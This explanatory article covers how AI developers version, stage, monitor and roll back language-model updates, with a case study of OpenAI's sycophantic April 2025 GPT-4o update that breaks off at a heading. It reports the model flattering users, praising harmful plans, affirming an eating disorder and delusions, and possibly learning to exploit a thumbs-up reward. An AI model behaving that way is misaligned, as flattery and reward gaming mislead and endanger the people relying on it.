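# Rolling Back Updates to Deployed Language Models

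## What an update changes and how it can be undone

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies offer such models in chat products (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok), in coding tools, and through APIs, the interfaces that other firms' software uses to send requests to a model. Developers change the systems behind these products many times a year. They intend the changes as improvements or savings, but some are regressions, which leave the system worse in some respect than the previous version. A company that finds a regression can return its users to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback or a revert, or repair the fault in a newer version, which they call fixing forward.

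In April 2025 OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first edited the standing instructions that steer the model, late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These two fixes changed different parts of the product, which are easiest to see by following a single request through them.

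### The path of a request

In some chat products, a router decides which model or server will answer a question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length before it answers, and a router that chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same question may go to a different model a month later even if neither model has changed. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. GPT-5.1 kept the router that November, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

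An update can also change the harness, the product software that manages a model's context, tools and settings. The harness does fairly little in a chat window but much more in a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files. There it runs the model's commands, returns the results, and controls how much of the earlier reasoning is sent along and how long the model thinks. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default thinking setting, called "effort", from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program looked frozen. The model had not changed, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

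The product then puts a system prompt in front of the conversation. The developer writes this prompt in ordinary language to tell the model how to behave, and can change it without retraining the model. Adding a line or two can affect performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. When its engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time, a method they call ablation, one of their tests showed that the prompt had lowered two models' performance by 3%.

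Only now does the text reach the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes from the weights a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Further code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability at "temperature" $T$ is

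$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At $T=1$ the first comes up about 73% of the time, at $T=0.5$ about 88%, and as $T$ approaches zero almost always. The drawn token is added to the text, and the computation starts again for the next one.

A fault in the serving stack, the hardware and software that turn the weights' outputs into text, can degrade answers even when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a case from August 2025. Anthropic's sampling code discards very improbable tokens before choosing one, and a compiler fault sometimes made it discard the most probable token too.

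The last layer is a set of filters. These are often classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers for prohibited content, and some act before the main model has written anything. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, the product can rerun the request on a less capable model and notify the user, according to an Anthropic help page. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 weakened answers to requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but did not announce a new model; Willison (2026) quotes the statement.

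### Why the answer does not show which layer changed

Nobody outside the company can tell from an answer which part of a deployed system has changed, partly for lack of labels. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes by where they occur: in the model itself, in the system around it (prompts, classifiers, routing, tools, the computing time allowed per answer), or at the surface, as when a chatbot and an API of the same name behave differently. They also checked what nine developers disclose. Seven of the nine run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of the seven states which dated version of its model the chatbot is using. None of the nine reports in its API responses how it routed the request.

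The wording of an answer also gives little evidence of what changed, because answers vary even without an update. Tokens are drawn at random, and the scores used in the draw vary slightly too. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out. Two identical requests may also run on different hardware. In addition, different changes can produce the same symptoms. A curt and forgetful reply could come from new weights, a length limit in the system prompt, a lower effort setting, or a harness that has dropped the earlier reasoning.

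Outsiders can detect some changes statistically. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. A lasting shift in the average probabilities indicated a change. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three in models with public weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. But the method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. When the researchers asked four of the providers what had happened, two did not reply and two declined to say.

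*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that needs only the text of the replies, not token probabilities. It looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model starts choosing the same token every time. Like the earlier test, this test detects a change but cannot identify the cause.

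Unexplained changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software. Companies can choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software component and can test it first, but a hosted model they build on may change without a new version number.

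Developers have a record of what they changed, which helps them trace a problem. When complaints about Claude Code mounted in the spring of 2026, Anthropic could confirm at once that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected, which left the product software as the possible source. Even so, three changes had reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like one vague decline. The serving faults of 2025 had also produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic at first found only two of those faults, which the incident record on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists on September 9. The postmortem eight days later describes three.

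### New weights and old weights

The weights are the layer that takes the most work to change. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it, and then puts it through post-training. OpenAI describes two stages of this for GPT-4o. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

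Fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights, if only slightly, so engineers could not have removed GPT-4o's new sycophancy by cutting out one part of the model, as they could delete a line from a prompt. More training might have reduced the sycophancy, but it would have produced another new version that needed its own testing.

A rollback avoids the problem because training does not have to overwrite the old weights. Post-training produces a new file of weights, and the earlier file stays in storage until somebody deletes it. To go back, the developer loads the old file onto servers and directs traffic there. This reverses the whole update, including any improvements. OpenAI's update had also contained work on memory and fresher data, and returning to the previous weights meant giving up whatever the new ones had gained from that work.

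Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model in service. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost step. It still retires models, because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Rolling back an update within days of its release is easier than reviving a model years later, because servers and software that suit the old weights are probably still available.

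### Five responses to a bad update

The choice is wider than reverting or repairing, and each option depends on something that the developer has kept or built beforehand.

| Response | What the developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | Adds or rewrites instructions and leaves the weights alone | A prompt that it can change separately from everything else |
| Switch a feature off | Withdraws the faulty function for a time | A switch that stops this function and spares the rest |
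| Revert | Restores the earlier weights, prompt, setting or code | The earlier version, intact, and software that still runs it |
| Fix forward | Releases a newer version without the fault | Knowledge of the cause, and a way to test the repair |
| Offer the old version beside the new | Lets users choose between them | The old weights, and servers to run them for as long as the offer lasts |

A prompt patch is quick but weak. OpenAI judges that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect on a model's output than post-training does. That fits the order of events in April 2025, when the Sunday-night patch was meant to reduce the harm until the old weights were restored.

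Switching a model off is an even blunter remedy, and it can be done without understanding the fault. In July 2025 Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to produce antisemitic replies after a code change brought obsolete instructions back into use. Its developer disabled the bot about 16 hours after the change went live and then removed the code, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). This works for a function that people can do without for a few days, but for a company's main product it amounts to an outage.

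A developer can revert a change at any layer, and needs to know only which change did harm, not why. But reverting also restores any problems the change had fixed. When Anthropic returned Claude Code's effort setting to high, it brought back the delays that had prompted the change, though users who minded the wait could choose a lower setting.

Fixing forward spares users that step backwards, but the developer has to find the cause first. Anthropic took over a week to trace and confirm another of the Claude Code faults, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Offering both versions, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o after launching GPT-5, suits cases where users disagree about whether the update was a regression.

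### Three clocks

How long a rollback took depends on when one starts to count, so it helps to measure three periods separately. The first runs from release, when the first users receive the change, to recognition, when the developer accepts that something is wrong with it. The second runs from recognition to the decision on a remedy that will end the problem. The third runs from that decision until the last affected user has either the old version back or the repaired one.

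For GPT-4o, the times taken to detect the problem, start the rollback and complete it are all known, at least to the day. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and by Sunday, about three days later, it was clear to the company that the model was misbehaving. It started the full rollback on Monday, a day or less after that. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The prompt patch did not end any of these three periods, though it presumably reduced the harm during them.

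Other delays are harder to divide into time before and after the problem was recognized. Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium on March 4, 2026, and restored it on April 7, 34 days later. Users began complaining soon after the change, and Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Nearly all of the 34 days came after recognition if that means the first complaints Anthropic acted on, but most came before it if that means accepting that the new default was a mistake. Either way, little of the delay was technical, because the fix was to change one default value.

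## How developers name, stage and keep model versions

On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT, to give it a more measured tone. The model's name in ChatGPT stayed the same, so users had to read OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* to learn of the change. Programs that used `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` through the API also got the new version automatically, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed two versions of the model there, dated December 11, 2025 and February 10, 2026.

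Anyone who preferred the old tone could go back to it only if the old version still had its own name and someone still hosted it.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its name often contains a date. For example, OpenAI's API offers GPT-5 both as the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and under the alias `gpt-5`, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. Customers who use the alias in a program get updates automatically. They can instead pin the model by using the dated name, which keeps the program on one version until somebody edits it.

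Customers can undo an alias update as long as the earlier snapshot stays available. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved `sora-2`, the alias for its video model, and several speech aliases to newer snapshots. It named the previous snapshots in the same notices, so customers could switch back by changing one line. Customers can't do this with `chat-latest`, the alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the model behind it at least five times between May 28 and November 24, 2026 without naming an earlier snapshot, and recommends other models for production use.

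A name without a date is not always an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a single fixed snapshot, and any revised version will get a new name. `claude-sonnet-4-5` has the same format but is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* told customers that such aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. OpenAI has also dropped the date from some names. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation for that model, lists only one version, `gpt-6-astra`, and a customer cannot tell from the name alone whether it will stay fixed.

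Google divides its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker assurance than Anthropic's. A "latest" alias moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and that release can be a preview model. In January 2026, Google pointed both `gemini-pro-latest` and `gemini-flash-latest` to preview models. A specific name can also become an alias. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 2026, it kept the name and pointed it to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

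### The limits of pinning

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling code. It tells customers that if a previously stable model starts behaving oddly, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. A customer who pins a model version can therefore still see a regression, and cannot avoid it by pinning an earlier version of the serving stack.

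OpenAI has made several changes of this kind under fixed names. On February 3, 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers by reworking the serving software, and stated that the weights were unchanged. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how they encoded images, which had made them worse at understanding pictures. The fix was an improvement, but anyone who had tested the models before then had tested a system that was no longer available. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

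Pinning also prevents customers from getting fixes automatically. If the developer corrects a fault in the weights by releasing a new snapshot, pinned customers keep the fault until they change the model name in their own code. They have to notice that a better version exists, test it, and decide when to switch.

### Chat users and the changing default

People who use a chat product have much less control. They can usually choose among a few models, but not among the versions of one model. In 2026 OpenAI changed three of its chat models without renaming them. On January 22 it rewrote part of GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the default personality more conversational, and the update that made it more measured followed on February 10. In March OpenAI cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. In May an update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced overlong answers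 and bullet points, and also removed canvas, a feature for editing text and code, from that model.

Release notes do not always explain how a new version differs from the previous one. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version but said it could not yet describe in detail how the responses had changed.

Settings can change in the same way. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who wanted the model to reason for longer. OpenAI restored the earlier Extended level on February 4. Until then, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before and could not select the version from before the change.

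Chat users get some warning before a model is removed. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. At the time, only paying users could reach either model, through a settings menu. Conversations begun with a removed model continue on a newer one, as happened automatically when OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 on March 11.

OpenAI retires models from its API and from ChatGPT on separate schedules. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but is keeping two dated snapshots in the API until January 14, 2027. Businesses have a stronger claim to advance notice because their programs may depend on the exact form of an answer. People can usually cope with a reworded answer, though a change of tone may matter more to them than to a business.

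### Upgrades through cloud resellers

Many companies buy access to a model from a cloud provider instead of from its developer. On Microsoft's Azure, a customer sets up a "deployment", a named connection to a particular model version, and chooses one of three update policies for it. The first policy moves the deployment to a new default version whenever Microsoft adopts one. The second moves it only when its current version retires. The third turns off automatic upgrades, so the deployment stays on its version and stops working on the retirement date.

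Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement. A customer whose deployment has moved can therefore move it back without waiting for OpenAI or Microsoft to admit a fault. But according to Microsoft's *Working with models*, only the Standard types of deployment support automatic updates. Microsoft also upgrades every deployment of a preview model. Both versions of GPT-5.2's chat model were previews, so customers had no right to keep the version they had, even though they could identify it by its date.

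Resellers also set their own retirement dates. Private DevOps, a vendor's blog, reported that Azure would retire the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on October 1, 2026, three and a half months before OpenAI retires it from its own API.

Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells models from several developers, keeps an outgoing model in a "legacy" state for at least six months, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* warns that customers may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it. A company that switches to a newer model, leaves the old one idle and discovers a problem in the third week may already be unable to switch back. Sending the old model an occasional request would presumably preserve access.

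### A staged rollout, step by step

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the order in which their users get a new version, and even less about the thresholds at which they stop a rollout. The general method comes from ordinary software engineering. Companies vary it and sometimes skip steps, but the usual sequence starts after the new version has passed offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts or tasks.

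First, employees use the new version for their own work. The developer collects crashes, bug reports and complaints, and stops the release if somebody finds a serious fault that others can reproduce. This catches obvious failures with little effort but is likely to miss rare ones, because even a large company has far fewer employees than users, and employees probably ask the model for different things than users do.

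The next stage is shadow traffic, in which the developer copies a sample of real requests to the new version but shows users only the old version's answers. Engineers can then compare the two versions' response times, failure rates, answer lengths and number of answers flagged by a safety classifier on identical requests. A jump in any of these is a reason to stop before users see the new version's answers. The method works badly for long conversations because users are replying to the old version, so the new version has to continue from answers that differ from its own. With a coding agent, engineers must also prevent the shadow copy from changing the user's real files.

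Only an A/B test shows how people react to a new version. The developer randomly assigns it to a small share of users, rather than to individual requests, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through. The developer compares how often the two groups click thumbs-down, regenerate an answer, abandon a conversation or return the next day. The developer stops the test if the new version's results are clearly worse or if safety flags rise.

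Small regressions need large tests. Suppose a share $p$ of users give a thumbs-down in a week, and the developer wants to detect a difference of $\delta$ between the groups. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the update raises the share from 2% to 2.2%, each group needs about 82,000 people. If it does so only among the 1% of users who write in a particular language, the developer has to examine that language separately, and each group needs about 8.2 million people to include enough of them. Nor does a larger test help if it measures the wrong thing. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had done well in a small A/B test, since users often like flattery.

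If the test goes well, the developer raises the share of users on the new version in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to half. It keeps watching the same measurements and also looks for faults that appear only under heavy load or on particular hardware. Engineers set limits in advance for errors, delays and safety flags. If one of these crosses its limit, an automatic control can return everyone to the old version before anyone knows the cause. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can hold the share steady and wait.

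OpenAI often stages its public rollouts by subscription plan instead. In June 2025, it released o3-pro to Pro and Team subscribers first, and to Enterprise and Edu customers a week later. This limits the initial load, but subscribers to different plans are not random samples. If Pro users complain more than Enterprise users, the cause may be differences between the users rather than the model.

At full release, the developer makes the new version the default for everyone or moves the alias to it. Unless the developer keeps a small group on the old version, it can then only compare current results with past ones, and has to separate the effect of the update from everything else that changed that week. Monitoring can still reveal a fault. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.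 OpenAI had intended the snapshot to improve response length, so monitoring only length would have missed the problem.

The last step is a soak period, during which the old version stays loaded and ready to take traffic. The developer watches for faults that take time to appear, such as those that occur only in long conversations or after a model has accumulated memories about a user. If the developer confirms a serious regression, they send traffic back to the old version. Once the soak period ends, the developer reassigns the old version's servers, and rolling back then requires deploying that version again. Some coding products release a new model version every few hours, which leaves little time for a soak period between releases.

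### What a rollback needs besides the old weights

Keeping an old version ready to take back all traffic immediately requires extra servers. If a service needs $N$ servers to handle all its traffic with either version, and a share $s$ of the traffic has moved to the new one, the new version needs $sN$ servers while the old one keeps $N$. The total is $(1+s)N$, which is twice the normal number at full release. A developer can avoid most of this increase by moving servers from the old version to the new as the rollout proceeds. But it then has to load the old weights back onto those servers before it can return all traffic to the old version, while still answering requests.

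Capacity is scarce enough to affect which old models customers can use. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to preserve capacity, and promised to keep serving them "until further notice". Google gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on November 2, a little over six weeks later.

Rolling back also requires that the surrounding software still work with the old version. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code. The new version used different names for its tools and edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Customers who ran these tools on their own computers had to adapt their programs, and the adapted programs would no longer work with the old agent. Google shut down the old version on October 5, so customers had 18 days to switch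 back.

Anthropic's API has a similar problem with the temperature setting, which an API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects for every model. A customer who adopts that version can go back to an older Claude model, but cannot restore the temperature they used before without also going back to an earlier API version. Microsoft considers changing the model and API version at the same time the riskiest kind of migration. It advises customers to test answer format, tool calls, speed, token use and any program that reads the output.

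A rollback also requires a saved copy of the old settings. A complete record of a version includes the system prompt, effort defaults, router rules and classifier thresholds as well as the weights. Engineers who restore old weights under a new system prompt create a combination that may never have run before. Customers need to keep their own records too. OpenAI let them store numbered versions of their prompts on its platform, but scheduled that service to end on November 30, 2026, and told them to move the prompts into their own code.

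### Retirement and preserved weights

Customers can go back to a model only until its retirement date, and the notice they get varies widely. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models in its API, three for specialised variants and image models, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. It gave three months for the snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, although they do not obviously fit any category with shorter notice. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice".

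Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Each retirement it announced from December 2025 to September 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. It set Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement for November 30, 2026, fourteen months after the date in the snapshot's name. Requests to a model fail after it is retired. When OpenAI retires a model, customers lose their fine-tuned versions of it the same day.

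Google sometimes redirects requests for one model to another instead of rejecting them. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro in December. On December 15, it will begin sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. The two models cost the same per token and accept the same requests. But Carbon can use more tokens for thinking, so answers may cost more and arrive later, and Google advised customers to check how long their programs wait for a reply.

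A redirect keeps a customer's program running, which is probably what most customers want. But it also switches the program to a new model, and a customer who missed the announcement may not find out until something goes wrong. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, which is disruptive but hard to overlook.

Customers may well lose access to a model while its weights still exist. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models but not to keep running them, and customers cannot download them. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users who value it to switch and prevents researchers from comparing it with its successors. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but has set no date. OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its retirement policy. It does invite customers to ask about dedicated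 capacity for a model after its shutdown, which it could offer only if it still had the weights.

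## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published that short post as it was withdrawing the update, and a longer postmortem on May 2. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous. OpenAI and the Times agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had seen the problem before release, and only the Times names the version OpenAI restored.

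### Separate changes, combined

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. For such an update, engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. The changes considered for April included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Employees called one of these versions HH.

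Testing adjustments one at a time can miss a fault that only the combination produces. OpenAI has not published its reward formula, but a simplified one shows how this can happen. Suppose that training rates each response by

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the score from the main reward signal, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the predicted chance that the user clicks thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight of the thumbs signal. A candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Without the thumbs signal, the candid response wins by 0.2. If engineers add the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.25, the candid response still wins, by 0.725 to 0.675.

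Now suppose another change, perhaps to the training data, raises the flattering response's main score to 0.7. With this change alone, the candid response still scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.725, and the model would learn to flatter. An engineer who had tested the two changes separately would have seen the candid response score higher both times.

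In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new thumbs signal probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Such an effect would be hard to find in advance. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that to test features that depend on a user's history, OpenAI would have to invent test users with histories, and could never cover the whole range.

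Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis. The teams that analyzed HH after its release concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's version, since user feedback is the main suspected cause in both. But a developer that blames one signal can reduce its weight, whereas one that blames a combination has to retest the whole combination whenever any part of it changes.

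Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks is risky because a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was pleasant, although a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means that something went wrong. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as always happens with thumbs ratings in a chat window. A standard reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one, but OpenAI seems to have trained a model to predict clicks on single responses. Lambert guesses that this reward was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one.

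OpenAI may have trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before this update. In its first post, OpenAI describes this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the new element may have been a separate reward signal built from the clicks. Some readers, including Simon Willison, took the postmortem to mean that OpenAI had not trained on this data before, which surprised them.

### Four kinds of check

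OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH did well on them, including those of behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on models emotionally, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

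The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking dangerous instructions. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Most of these tests would not have detected the flattery, because a person whom ChatGPT flatters into a bad decision is not attacking the model. OpenAI reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for frontier models and risky new product features. It does not report any red teaming for this update.

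OpenAI then ran A/B tests on the finalists with a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

These results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, and the A/B test counted them as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to get clicks by flattering users would pass even if they eventually tired of the flattery. The company later concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

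The fact that users return more often also does not show that they are better off. In a study that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but it is still a reason not to treat more use as a benefit in itself.

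The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to a new model at length and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. Some of them said HH felt slightly off.

According to OpenAI's postmortem, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

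Both could be true if the testers raised the matter in chat but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the newspaper's sources are right, though, adding a test for sycophancy addresses only part of the failure, because testers had already noticed the problem and their judgment did not stop the launch.

### Why OpenAI launched anyway

OpenAI describes the decision to release the update as a choice between following good test results and following the subjective impressions of a few experts. It followed the test results, mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

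Lambert finds the mistake easy to understand. A company like OpenAI can consult hundreds of measurements before a release, and in this case they looked strong and only the testers had doubts. Researchers build their careers on improving scores, and a feeling that a model is odd is hard to defend in a meeting. Lambert adds that odd models are common and that testers often can't tell whether the fault is real.

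Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more stress on commercial measures. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

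Lambert, writing in May 2025, rejected the theory that OpenAI had deliberately made the model flattering. People who train model behaviour at several laboratories had told Lambert that user retention was not among their concerns. The newspaper's later reporting does not directly contradict this, since the people who train a model and the people who choose which version to release can have different priorities. But it makes it harder to call the episode purely a training error, because a selection process that favoured versions users returned to daily could pick a flattering model without anyone intending it.

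### What users saw

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. In that day's release notes, the company listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It did not mention the new reward signal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

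Complaints began right away. Some of the answers people posted were merely silly. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong" and that the user had prioritized what mattered most to them.

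Other answers could have done real damage:

- A user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."
- A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).
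- After an hour of conversation, another user reported, the model began insisting that this person was a divine messenger from God.
- One user said that the model had openly endorsed ideas related to terrorism.

Most of this evidence is screenshots and reports on social media, some posted by people who were testing the model. In what appears to be the radio-signals exchange, the user was only pretending to have delusions, according to VentureBeat. The examples therefore show how HH would respond when somebody pushed it, but give little idea of how often it responded that way to people who were really ill. One crude measure of frequency comes from Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, who reported receiving at least ten times as many emails a day containing "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" after the update as before.

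### From the first complaints to the rollback

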